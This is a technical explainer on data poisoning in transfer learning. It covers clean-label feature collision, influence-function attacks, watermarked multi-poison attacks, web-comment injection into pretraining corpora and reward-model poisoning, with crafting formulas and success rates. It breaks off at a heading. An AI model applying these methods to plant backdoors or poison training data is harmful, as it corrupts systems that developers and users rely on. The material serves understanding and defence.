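# Data poisoning of pretrained and fine-tuned models: attack conditions and success rates

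## What is a transfer learning pipeline, and where can poisoned data enter it?

In transfer learning, a developer takes a neural network that somebody else has trained on a large, general dataset and trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. This saves computing time and lets a developer with only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples build a usable classifier. But the finished model depends on data that the developer did not collect and, if it came from the open web, could not realistically read through.

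Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts the attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error rate. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on particular inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a chosen pattern and otherwise leaves its behaviour unchanged. Developers can usually spot an indiscriminate attack because accuracy on ordinary test data falls, whereas targeted and backdoor attacks barely change overall accuracy. Cinà and colleagues knew of no indiscriminate attacks designed for fine-tuned models.

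Some poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. Cinà and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive language from its users, and a group of extremists who corrupted Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged as "Jewish baby strollers". Both cases are cruder than the attacks researchers study, in which the attacker computes each malicious example to target a particular model.

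### From pretraining to deployment

The example throughout is a classifier that tells dogs from fish, a task used by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Its pipeline has four stages. In pretraining, an organisation trains a large image network, InceptionV3, on ImageNet, a big public collection of labelled photographs. It then releases the weights, the numbers set by training. In the adaptation stage, a developer downloads the weights and trains the network to separate 900 pictures of dogs from 900 of fish. At deployment, the classifier labels new photographs. An attacker can act on the pretraining data, the released weights or the fine-tuning data.

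Pretraining data is the largest of these openings and the hardest to aim at. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that large datasets sometimes sit in pieces on many servers or domains, so that whoever controls one server controls a piece of the dataset. An attacker without a server can try to write on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, split that route into three conditions: the page must accept text from outsiders, the crawler must capture the text, and the text must survive the filters with which developers clean web data. The chance that a planted text ends up in the training corpus is the product

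P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

For public comment sections, Graf and colleagues estimate the factors at 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus must attempt to post on n/0.0013 pages, or roughly 75,000 pages for 100 documents. Posting that many comments is more practical for a script than for a person. The estimate comes from a simulation that replaced existing comments with the researchers' own text in stored copies of web pages, with nothing posted live. The first factor may be somewhat high because it counts every page with detected comments, whether or not strangers can post there without an account. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on a page, but they did not work as a way to insert poisoned data because the plain text that crawlers extract omits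 their main content.

An attacker can also take a more direct route through the released weights, by publishing a poisoned pretrained model or tampering with an existing one, without having to get anything past a crawler or a filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this model poisoning and distinguishes it from data poisoning, in which the attacker controls only training examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, includes under model poisoning both direct edits to the weights and backdoors that become active only once the victim fine-tunes the model. The victim's further training makes the attack harder. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) considers an attacker who has the victim's whole fine-tuning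 dataset, which can happen when it is public, and a weaker one who has only a dataset for a similar task from a different domain. Neither attacker knows the victim's learning rate or optimiser, the settings that govern how training adjusts the weights. The poisoned model must also perform well on clean data, because the victim can test it before using it.

Poisoned data can also enter through the fine-tuning set, which in the example is the 1,800 photographs. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, note that many practitioners assemble such datasets from emails received, files uploaded or profiles scraped, with nothing to keep a malicious contributor out. Shafahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who leaves images online and waits for a bot to collect them. Language models can be poisoned at more stages. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data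 Poisoning in Deep Learning*, count pretraining, fine-tuning and preference alignment (further training on judgements about which answers are better) as separate points of attack. Vassilev and colleagues add that developers may deliberately collect the data for the later stages from large numbers of people.

### Which weights change

How much of the pretrained network the developer retrains makes a great difference to the attacker. Most image classifiers consist of a long feature extractor, which turns an image x into a vector of numbers f(x), its features, and a short final layer, which turns the features into one score per class:

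scores(x) = W f(x) + b.

InceptionV3 produces 2,048 features for each image. The final layer has 2,048 weights (W) and a constant (b) for each of the two classes, "dog" and "fish". A class's score is the weighted sum of the features plus its constant, and the model predicts the class with the higher score.

In frozen-extractor transfer, the developer discards the old final layer and trains a new W and b on the dog and fish pictures, leaving the weights in f unchanged. End-to-end fine-tuning starts from the same released weights but updates all the layers, so f changes too. Training from scratch uses no pretrained model and starts every weight at a random value. An attacker who has downloaded the released network can compute f(x) for any image and knows that, in the frozen case, the victim's finished model will compute the same vector. After end-to-end fine-tuning, the vector may differ, and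 if the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to compute beforehand.

Papers use "fine-tuning" and "transfer learning" inconsistently. Cinà and colleagues write "fine-tuning" for the case in which only the final classifier changes, while Shafahi and colleagues reserve "transfer learning" for that case. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) uses "fine-tuning" more broadly, for any case in which a victim downloads a pretrained model and trains it on collected data. The word "transfer" can also mislead because, as Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, several well-known attacks were tested with fine-tuning data from the same dataset as the pretraining data, whereas developers in practice adapt models to new data.

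### The parts of an attack

Suppose an attacker wants the finished classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish, the target, as a dog. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base. The altered picture, called a poison, goes into the fine-tuning data. The attacker neither alters the target nor adds it to the training set. In a clean-label attack, the poison carries the label an honest labeller would give it, in this case "dog". The developer then trains the classifier on the 1,800 clean pictures and the poison. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels the target as a dog.

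Researchers call this a triggerless attack because the attacker does nothing to the target at test time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to associate a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image, with the label "dog", and later adds the square to any fish picture they want classified as a dog. One backdoor can work on many inputs, but somebody has to place the trigger in each of them. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

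Poisoning of either sort differs from evasion, the better-known attack on image classifiers, in which the model is sound and its training data is clean. In evasion, the attacker alters the pixels of the fish picture at test time until the deployed model misclassifies it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Evasion works only if the attacker can change the input. Shafahi and colleagues describe a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can send its own messages to people in the organisation whose mail trains the filter. Similarly, a guard at a security desk will not let a visitor wear strange glasses to confuse the face recogniser, but the visitor's associates may have put photographs online months before, where they could be collected as training data.

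The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model and its weights, which in the example means having the same copy of InceptionV3. A black-box attacker knows neither. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. An attacker who lacks the victim's model can still craft poisons on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope they also work on the victim's. Cinà and colleagues remark that papers often call such attacks black-box even though they assume partial knowledge, at least enough to collect similar data for training the surrogate.

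Papers also differ on where white-box attacks end and grey-box attacks begin. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and its weights but not the victim's training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues class this as white-box, but it would be grey-box under the NIST definition, which also requires knowledge of the training data. The looser definition is more useful for transfer learning, because pretrained weights are often public while the fine-tuning set is private. Cinà and colleagues list knowledge of the test data separately. A triggerless attacker normally needs the exact target image in advance, and poisons made for one photograph of a fish should not be expected to work on another.

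### Counting successes and poisons

An attack succeeds only if the model gives the target the label the attacker chose. In a two-class task, any misclassification meets this condition, since a fish that is not labelled "fish" must be labelled "dog". If the task also includes cats, an attacker who wants the fish labelled "dog" fails when the model labels it "cat", even though the model has made an error. Shafahi and colleagues score their attacks this way, and Schwarzschild and colleagues also require misclassification as a specified class. Counting any wrong label as a success would give success rates at least as high.

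The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet this standard. One attempt usually means choosing a target and one or more bases, crafting the poisons, training the victim's model on the poisoned data and checking one prediction. This takes a lot of computation, so experiments tend to be small. Schwarzschild and colleagues report the standard error √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed success rate and N is the number of attempts. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for 30 attempts and 5 for 100, so a difference of a few points between two attacks in small experiments may be due to chance.

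The poison budget is the amount of poisoned data the attacker may use, and papers give it either as a count or as a share of the training set. One poisoned image added to the 1,800 dog and fish pictures is about 0.056% of the set. Fifty among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, are 0.1%. The second budget is fifty times the first by count but less than twice as large by share. Both shares are far below the 10% upper limit of the lowest band used by Cinà and colleagues.

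The count measures how much work the attacker has to do, while the share measures how diluted the poison is among clean examples. Readers should check the denominator of any share, because it varies between papers. The 0.056% is a share of the fine-tuning set alone and excludes the much larger number of pictures used in pretraining. Graf and colleagues measure poison as a fraction of tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes, where others count documents. Schwarzschild and colleagues object to the percentage as the standard measure because the same percentage can mean different success rates on datasets of different sizes. For language models, the choice between count and share is disputed, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports using the count.

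### Why clean labels make the problem hard

An attacker who controlled the labels could add the target itself, the fish photograph, to the training set with the label "dog". A network with enough capacity to fit every training example will memorise this one too, and will repeat the wrong label when given the same photograph at test time. Vassilev and colleagues say researchers study targeted poisoning mostly with clean labels because this attack, called label flipping, is too easy to be interesting.

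It also requires control over labels, which attackers often lack. Anyone can put a picture on the web, but the developer's staff may label it themselves, and a reviewer who finds a fish labelled "dog" will correct the label or discard the picture. In malware detection, an attacker can likewise submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or some other outside process assigns the label.

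A clean-label attacker therefore has to change how the model classifies one specific fish by contributing only pictures of dogs. Ordinary dog pictures won't work because they only teach the classifier what dogs look like, so the attacker has to alter them in ways that affect how the network classifies the fish. To keep the altered pictures looking like dogs to a person, many experiments set a perturbation bound, the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. A bound of 8 lets each value change by about 3% of the full range. Within such limits, the attacker can exploit the difference between what a person sees in an image and what the feature extractor computes from it. Feature collision does this by crafting a poison that looks like its base image (the dog) but has nearly the same features as the target (the fish).

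## How can one correctly labelled image change a classifier built on frozen features?

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) changed individual predictions of a dog-versus-fish classifier by altering one of its training images. To their knowledge, they were the first to show that imperceptible changes to training images could change the predictions of an otherwise accurate neural network. Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and task for feature collision a year later, so the two methods can be compared fairly closely.

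### Influence functions

Koh and Liang mainly wanted to explain predictions by asking how a model's answer on a test image would differ if one training example were missing. Deleting the example and retraining the model would show this, but repeating this for every example takes far too long. An influence function estimates the result without retraining.

Training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures the model's error on example z and is close to zero when the model confidently gives z its correct label. Suppose z counts for slightly more than the other examples, by an extra weight ε. The best weights then shift at the rate

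dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇θL(z, θ).

The gradient ∇θL(z, θ) is the direction in weight space that raises the loss on z fastest, and the minus sign reverses it. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights shift more in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and less in directions where it curves sharply. Deleting z is equivalent to setting ε to −1/n.

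An attacker needs to know about pixels, so Koh and Liang differentiate once more, with respect to the pixel values x of the training image, and combine the result with the gradient of the loss on the test image:

I(z, z_test) = −∇θL(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇x∇θL(z, θ).

The attack uses one number for each pixel value in the training image. A positive number means that raising the value and retraining should increase the loss on the test image, and a negative number means that lowering it should. If the attacker changes every pixel value in the direction that increases the loss, the retrained classifier may mislabel the test image.

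The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have. With a frozen extractor, however, training is just logistic regression on the features, which comes much closer to meeting the assumption. When Koh and Liang tested logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, the estimated effects of removing training examples closely matched the effects of retraining without them.

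Koh and Liang used InceptionV3 as a frozen feature extractor and trained the final layer on 1,800 dog and fish pictures. The resulting classifier labelled 591 of 600 test pictures correctly, and they targeted each of those 591 separately. To alter a training picture, they moved each pixel value a small step in the harmful direction, retrained the final layer and recalculated the influence, repeating this for 100 rounds. Altering one training picture flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 targets (57%). Altering two raised the share to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

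One altered picture can also affect several targets. Koh and Liang took 30 pictures of one dog in various poses and altered a single training picture to raise the average loss on all of them, which flipped the model's predictions on 16. That training picture contained both a dog and a fish, and the model's confidence in its label was 77%, the lowest in the training set. The next lowest was 90%. Ambiguous pictures are good ones to alter because, in logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to its correct label. An example with q = 0.77 therefore has a gradient 23 times as large as one with q = 0.99 and features of the same size.

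Koh and Liang kept the pixel changes so small that every altered picture rounded to the same 8-bit values (whole numbers from 0 to 255) as the original. Ordinary image files store only those rounded values, so saving the picture in one would erase the attack. The experiment shows how sensitive the classifier is to its training pictures, but an attacker who leaves image files on the web would need somewhat larger changes.

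The altered pictures moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class when both were measured in pixels, but by about 100% when both were measured in InceptionV3's features. Koh and Liang point out that a defender who examines the features might therefore detect the attack.

The attacker also needs the victim's training set, because H is an average over that set and the attacker retrains on it in every round. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows. The attack moves an image in a direction in which the clean examples vary little, and a larger set presumably leaves fewer such directions.

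In *Infusion*, an influence-based poisoning attack, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues make small edits to 100 CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.2% of the training data, and find that this can compete with inserting explicit poisons. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that *Infusion* changes behaviour reliably only in vision models, and that the effect of the edits shrinks when transformers and language models train for longer. For defenders, *Delta-Influence* reports that current influence functions often fail to trace a poisoned model's abnormal behaviour back to the poisons that caused it.

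### The feature-collision objective

Shafahi and colleagues dropped the estimate of what retraining would do. The final layer receives only features, so if a dog picture has nearly the same features as the target fish, the layer will find it hard to give the two pictures different labels. The attacker therefore looks for the picture

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the target, b is the base and x is a candidate poison. The notation ‖·‖² means the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences over all features or all pixel values. Making ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² small gives the poison the features of the fish, and making ‖x − b‖² small keeps it looking like the original dog. The number β sets how much the attacker cares about appearance. If β is too large, the poison stays close to the base and never reaches the fish's features, and if it is too small, a person reviewing the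 data may notice that the picture looks odd.

Both distances can be small at once because f is highly nonlinear, so many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the features. Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness, and the finished poison is itself one, since a classifier trained only on clean data would label it as a fish. Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels is a standard defence against evasion, and Shafahi and colleagues remark that their attack uses a side effect of this defence. As the network gets better at recognising the altered dog, it starts to mistake the real fish for a dog.

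The algorithm starts with x₀ = b and repeats two steps. The forward step moves the picture towards the target's features:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ − λ∇ₓ‖f(xᵢ₋₁) − f(t)‖².

The attacker computes this gradient by working backwards through the network from the features to the pixels, and λ is the step size. The backward step then pulls the result towards the base:

xᵢ = (x̂ᵢ + λβb)/(1 + λβ).

The backward step takes a weighted average of the new picture and the original dog picture. Suppose λβ = 0.25 and one pixel has the value 100 in the original. If the forward step raises it to 110, the backward step returns (110 + 0.25 × 100)/1.25 = 108. The next forward step starts from 108 and may raise the value again if this still brings the features closer to those of the fish. Pixels that make little difference to the features move back towards their original values.

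Because ImageNet pictures vary in size, Shafahi and colleagues set β to 0.25 × 2,048²/(dim b)², where dim b is the dimensionality of the base image. They report that the attack works with any base image but needs fewer rounds when the image has a higher resolution.

Another version of the attack replaces the β term with a bound on how far each pixel can move from its value in the base image. After each gradient step, the attacker resets any pixel that exceeds the bound to the nearest permitted value. With a bound of 2, the success rate was the same as for the main version.

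Unlike the influence method, feature collision doesn't require the training set, and the attacker can craft the poison without training a classifier.

### One poison in each of 1,099 trials

In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues used each of their 1,099 test pictures (698 dogs and 401 fish) once as the target. They had first removed test pictures that also appeared in the training set, because an attacker could succeed trivially by using the same picture as both base and target. For each trial, they took a base from the test set and ran the algorithm for at most 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They based this threshold on the smallest distance between any two training pictures. They then added the single poison to the 1,800 clean training pictures and trained a new final layer from random weights for 100 passes through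 the data.

The poisoned model mislabelled the target in all 1,099 trials, giving the wrong label a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test pictures, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. The average drop equals about two pictures, one of which is the target itself.

At its original accuracy of 99.5%, the clean model would already have mislabelled five or six of the targets, too few to affect the result. If the trials were independent, 1,099 without a failure would suggest a true failure rate below about 0.3% for this network, task and training procedure.

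The gap between 100% here and 57% for influence functions somewhat overstates the advantage of feature collision. Shafahi and colleagues say they chose the bound of 2 to match Koh and Liang, but the 8-bit condition Koh and Liang describe is tighter. Koh and Liang also altered a picture already in the training set, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. Even so, the feature-collision attack had a higher success rate although the attacker knew less.

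In a further test, Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cat pictures as a third class. They made one poison for each of 100 randomly chosen targets, and all 100 attacks succeeded. Accuracy on clean test pictures was 96.4%.

### Fitting the poison

Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. They attribute their own 100% rate to having more trainable weights in the final layer (2,048) than training examples (1,801), which lets the layer fit every example, including the poison.

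To see why, note that only the difference between the dog score and the fish score decides the label. Let w be the 2,048 dog weights minus the 2,048 fish weights, and c the difference between the two constants. The classifier answers "dog" when

s(x) = w·f(x) + c

is positive and "fish" when it is negative. Asking for s(x) = 1 on every dog and s(x) = −1 on every fish gives 1,801 equations in 2,048 unknown weights. With more unknowns than equations, there is a solution for any assignment of labels, as long as no picture's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others. Shafahi and colleagues require only that the data contain no duplicates, which is not quite enough, since distinct pictures can also have dependent features. In practice this caused no trouble. In every experiment the final layer classified all the training examples correctly, and the training loss was below 0.00001 after 100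 passes.

For three classes, Shafahi and colleagues count 2,048 × 3 = 6,144 weights against about 2,700 examples and suggest that extra classes can help the attacker by adding weights. This version of the argument is weaker because counting weights no longer guarantees that the layer can fit every possible labelling. With more examples than features, some feature vectors must be weighted sums of others, and each example now has to satisfy a condition on two score differences. The layer did fit the actual labels, which is better evidence than the weight count.

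Fitting the poison still doesn't guarantee that the target gets the same label. The scores of the two pictures are related by

s(t) = s(p) + w·(f(t) − f(p)).

If the poison and the target have the same features, the last term is zero and the two scores are equal. Any classifier that labels the poison "dog" must then label the target "dog" too. If their features differ slightly, the last term can lower the target's score by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the two feature vectors. Dividing by ‖w‖ turns scores into distances from the boundary, the flat surface on which s(x) = 0. The attack is therefore certain to succeed if the poison lies on the dog side and is farther from the boundary than from the target. The attacker can control the poison's distance from the target when crafting it, but its distance from the boundary depends on the rest of the training data.

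### How the boundary rotates

The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so changing the direction of w rotates the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues trained the final layer with and without the poison and found an average angle of 23 degrees between the two weight vectors. Some of this could come from the random starting weights, unless the two runs shared them. Most of the change happened in the first pass through the data, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on particular training settings.

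One example among 1,801 can turn the boundary this far because the clean pictures soon have little effect on it. Dogs and fish are easy to tell apart in InceptionV3's features, so after a little training the model gives most clean pictures their correct label with high probability, and their gradients fall close to zero. The poison has the features of a fish but the label "dog", so its loss stays high. If the model gives the poison's label a probability of 1%, the poison contributes 0.99 times its feature vector to the gradient. That is as much as 99 clean pictures contribute if their features are the same size and the model gives each correct label a probability of 99%. Training keeps adjusting w until the poison is on the dog side.

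Many boundaries fit all the training examples, and which side the target falls on depends on which boundary training finds. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on logistic regression tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training example. Their result requires separable data, meaning that some flat boundary puts every example on its correct side. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that data are separable with high probability when features far outnumber examples. In the InceptionV3 experiment, features outnumber examples by only about 14%, but the final layer did separate the data.

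The maximum-margin boundary is useful for illustration because it is easy to work out by hand for a few points. It only approximates the boundary that the developer's training produces, because Soudry and colleagues show that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary very slowly, and Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 100 passes and used Adam, a different optimiser.

### A worked example in two dimensions

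Suppose the extractor produces two features, and the training set contains one dog at (−2, 0) and one fish at (2, 0). The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line x = 0, which is 2 units from each point. The target is a fish at (1, 3). It is not in the training set, and the clean classifier labels it correctly because it lies to the right of the line.

The attacker now adds a poison at (0.9, 3) with the label "dog". It is 0.1 units from the target and also to the right of the old line, so the old boundary misclassifies it. The new boundary has to keep both dogs on one side and the fish at (2, 0) on the other, with as much room as possible. It runs parallel to the line through the two dogs, and its equation is

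3x − 2.9y = 0.

Substituting the three training points gives −6 for each dog and +6 for the fish, so all three are 6/√(3² + 2.9²) ≈ 1.44 units from the boundary. The target gives 3 × 1 − 2.9 × 3 = −5.7, which puts it on the dog side, so the attack succeeds.

The boundary was perpendicular to (1, 0) and is now perpendicular to (3, −2.9), a rotation of arctan(2.9/3), or about 44 degrees. Both clean examples are still classified correctly, although the margin has shrunk from 2 to 1.44. The target could not stay on the fish side, because it is only 0.1 units from the poison, which is 1.44 units from the boundary on the other side.

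Now add one more clean fish, at (1.05, 3), just beyond the target. The closest pair of opposite examples is now the poison at (0.9, 3) and this fish, only 0.15 units apart. The maximum-margin boundary runs halfway between them, along the vertical line

x = 0.975.

The final layer still fits every training example, including the poison, which it classifies as a dog. But the poison is now only 0.075 units from the boundary, so the target, 0.1 units to the poison's right, is 0.025 units into the fish side and the attack fails. The boundary has moved sideways from its original position without rotating.

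The attacker can make the attack work again by moving the poison closer to the target in feature space. A poison at (0.96, 3) puts the boundary at x = 1.005, so the target is misclassified again. In this arrangement, the poison has to be closer to the target than the clean fish is. This is a reason for stopping at 3 units in the InceptionV3 experiment, since a poison that reached that threshold was closer to its target than any two training pictures were to each other. The threshold did not guarantee success, because a target from the test set could still have had a training picture of its own class nearby.

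Shafahi and colleagues advise an attacker who can choose the target to pick either an outlier, which is an image far from most training examples, or an image already close to the boundary. The boundary can move to capture an outlier without misclassifying many clean images, and it needs to move only slightly to capture a target near it. They add that a two-dimensional drawing understates how easy such targets are to find in a high-dimensional space.

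### How far the result extends

With many dimensions, there are many directions in which clean examples barely vary, and the boundary can rotate in these at little cost. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, use this to prove that one poison can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. Their attacker chooses a random direction and places the poison at distance r along it. In a space with enough dimensions, this direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean example. If the cosine of the angle between them is never larger than τ in size and none of the n clean examples is longer than R, the combined pull of the clean examples along that direction is at most nτR. The poison overcomes this pull if

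r(r − nτR) > 1/C,

where C is the weight that training gives to errors. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set and bounds such as R, but no individual example.

Peinemann and colleagues leave aside whether a defender would notice the poison, which may be far larger than any clean example. Unlike feature collision, their attack is a backdoor, so the attacker must also place a trigger in each input at test time. The trigger is a multiple of the poison.

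The success rate of feature collision depends heavily on the extractor and the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ResNet-18, another image network, as a frozen extractor and poisoned 1% of the training data. They measured success rates of 28.4% on easy targets and 1.2% on hard ones.

The attack also relies on the extractor staying frozen, but developers still freeze extractors in systems much newer than InceptionV3. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision to the training of image generators on human preferences. For this training, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices to score images. Most such models contain a frozen or partly frozen encoder such as CLIP or BLIP. The attacker makes an image that looks harmless to the people judging it but has nearly the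 same encoder features as an image of some target concept. When this image appears in the data as the preferred one, the reward model learns to favour the target concept.

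## Why does fine-tuning every layer take dozens of poisons and careful tuning?

Feature collision relies on the victim model's features staying fixed during training, but end-to-end fine-tuning on a poison also changes the layers that compute its features. Shafahi and colleagues tried feature collision in this setting, and the single poison they examined closely failed. They then developed a version that used about 50 poisons per target and succeeded in roughly 60% of trials.

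Shafahi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a scaled-down AlexNet, an early image classifier. They kept the network small because measuring a success rate meant retraining it hundreds of times. It has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, followed by three fully connected layers. The last layer turns 192 features into scores for ten classes. After 200 passes through clean data, the network classified every training picture correctly but only 74.5% of the test pictures. The victim starts from these weights and trains all the layers for another 10 passes on data that includes the poisons.

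### Where a single poison ends up

The single-poison experiment used an airplane as the target and a frog as the base. Crafting succeeded in making the poison's features overlap with the target's in the clean model. After retraining, however, the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, the target's were still among those of the airplanes, and the final layer's boundary had not moved.

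Shafahi and colleagues saw this by projecting the features onto a plane. One axis runs between the centres of the two classes, and the other is chosen so that the plane contains the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The projection preserves each picture's distance from the boundary, so it would have shown the target crossing if that had happened.

Training has to put the poison on the frog side of the boundary. With a frozen extractor, it can only do this by moving the boundary, which puts the target on the frog side too. In end-to-end fine-tuning, training can change the poison's features instead. The poison is a picture of a frog plus a faint pattern that the network turns into airplane features. If training weakens the network's response to that pattern, the poison has frog features again. Ordinary pictures, including the target, contain hardly any of the pattern, so their features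 barely change.

Shafahi and colleagues say this happens as training corrects imperfections in the early layers' filters. Their evidence shows that something before the final layer changed, but not that the change was in the early layers. They conclude that crafting the poison and retraining the network work against each other, and that one poison may not be enough even when the target is an extreme outlier.

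### Blending the target into many bases

The remedy is to give the poisons something in common with the target that training cannot remove so easily. The attacker picks a number of different pictures from the base class and blends a faint copy of the target into each one:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b.

Here γ is the watermark opacity. If a pixel is 200 in the frog picture and 100 in the airplane picture, an opacity of 30% gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 200 = 170. The attacker then runs the collision algorithm starting from each blended picture. The blended picture also replaces b in the objective, so the algorithm keeps the poison close to the blend instead of pulling it back toward the original frog. The attacker then adds all the poisons to the training data with the label "frog".

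A change of 30 in one pixel is well above the perturbation bound of 8 used in many experiments, and at 30% opacity the largest possible change is 76. The attack therefore counts as clean-label only if people overlook the watermark. Shafahi and colleagues judged that in CIFAR-10's small pictures a 30% watermark is often hard to recognise, but a 50% watermark is noticeable. Dog pictures with a bird blended in looked cleaner than frog pictures with an airplane blended in. They argue that a reviewer who doesn't know the target and never sees the poisons side by side would probably not flag them, but they report no test with human labellers. For larger pictures, they suggest hiding the target where it looks natural, such as placing an airplane in the sky behind a frog, or adding Bob to group photographs of Alice to have him recognised as her.

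A simplified calculation shows why both the watermark and the variety of bases help. Suppose the features are a linear function of the pixels, the final layer stays fixed, and all n poisons start with the target's features. Each poison then pushes the features in the same direction v, towards the base class. One training step of size η moves the features of any picture x by

Δf(x) = ηv(p₁·x + p₂·x + … + pₙ·x).

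A picture's features move further the more its pixels overlap with those of the poisons. To keep the arithmetic simple, give every original picture length 1, let different pictures have no overlap, and ignore the small changes the collision algorithm makes. The movements, in multiples of ηv, are:

| Poisons | Movement of each poison | Movement of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no watermark | 1 | 0 |
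| 1, 30% opacity | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| 50 from different bases, no watermark | 1 | 0 |
| 50 from one base, 30% opacity | 29 | 15 |
| 50 from different bases, 30% opacity | 4.99 | 15 |

Training keeps pushing the poisons until they are on the base class's side. If they all come from one base, the target has by then moved only about half as far as the poisons and may still be in its own class. With 50 different bases, it has moved three times as far as the poisons. The frogs in the 50 poisons differ, so the pushes on them mostly don't add up, but the pushes on the faint airplane do because it is the same in every poison.

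The calculation can't predict how many poisons an attacker needs, because real networks are nonlinear and the clean airplanes in the training set limit how far the target's features move. It also gives a higher ratio of target movement to poison movement at 20% opacity than at 30%, although the attack worked less well at 20%.

Shafahi and colleagues explain the role of the bases in terms of the network's capacity. To resist the attack, the network would need features that separate the target from every poison while keeping it grouped with the other airplanes. They found that their moderately sized network failed to do this when the bases were varied enough.

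### Leaving out one ingredient

To check whether the attack needs all its parts, Shafahi and colleagues attacked one airplane with 50 poisons and then repeated the attack with one part missing each time. The clean model gave this target a probability of about 70% of being an airplane. The full attack succeeded, and most of the movement happened in the first pass through the data. The three reduced versions all failed:

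- When all the poisons came from the same frog picture, retraining amounted to ordinary adversarial training, which makes the network robust to altered copies of that picture.
- When the attacker blended in the target but skipped the collision step, the attack failed too. A likely reason is that the network already classified many of the blended frogs as frogs. Their loss would then be low, and training on them would change little.
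- When the attacker ran the collision step on many bases without the watermark, the poisons had no lasting overlap with the target.

Shafahi and colleagues say this verifies that the attack requires all three techniques. That claim is too strong for an experiment illustrated with a single target, since a reduced version could still work on easier ones. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), which compares its own rival attack with feature collision in this setting, gives some outside support for the watermark's importance, calling it critical to the original result.

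### Why the target moves and the boundary doesn't

In the successful attacks, the final boundary rotated by only fractions of a degree, compared with an average of 23 degrees in the frozen experiment. Instead, retraining moved the target's features from the airplane region into the frog region, along with those of the poisons. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that poisoning works by a fundamentally different mechanism when all the layers can change.

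This is plausible because most of the trainable weights are in earlier layers. The final layer has 192 × 10 = 1,920 weights, while the layer before it has 384 × 192 = 73,728. Small changes to many earlier weights can add up to a large change in the features, so training can fit the poisons while barely changing the final layer.

But the two experiments differ in more than which layers are trainable. In the frozen experiment, the final layer started from random weights and trained at a learning rate of 0.01 for 100 passes. In the end-to-end experiment, it started from already trained weights and trained at 0.0000185 for 10 passes. That learning rate is about 540 times lower, which would have kept the boundary steadier even with the other layers frozen. A fairer comparison would freeze the AlexNet's extractor and retrain its final layer with the same starting weights and learning rate. The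 movement of the target's features is therefore better evidence for the new mechanism than the difference in angles.

### How often the attack succeeds

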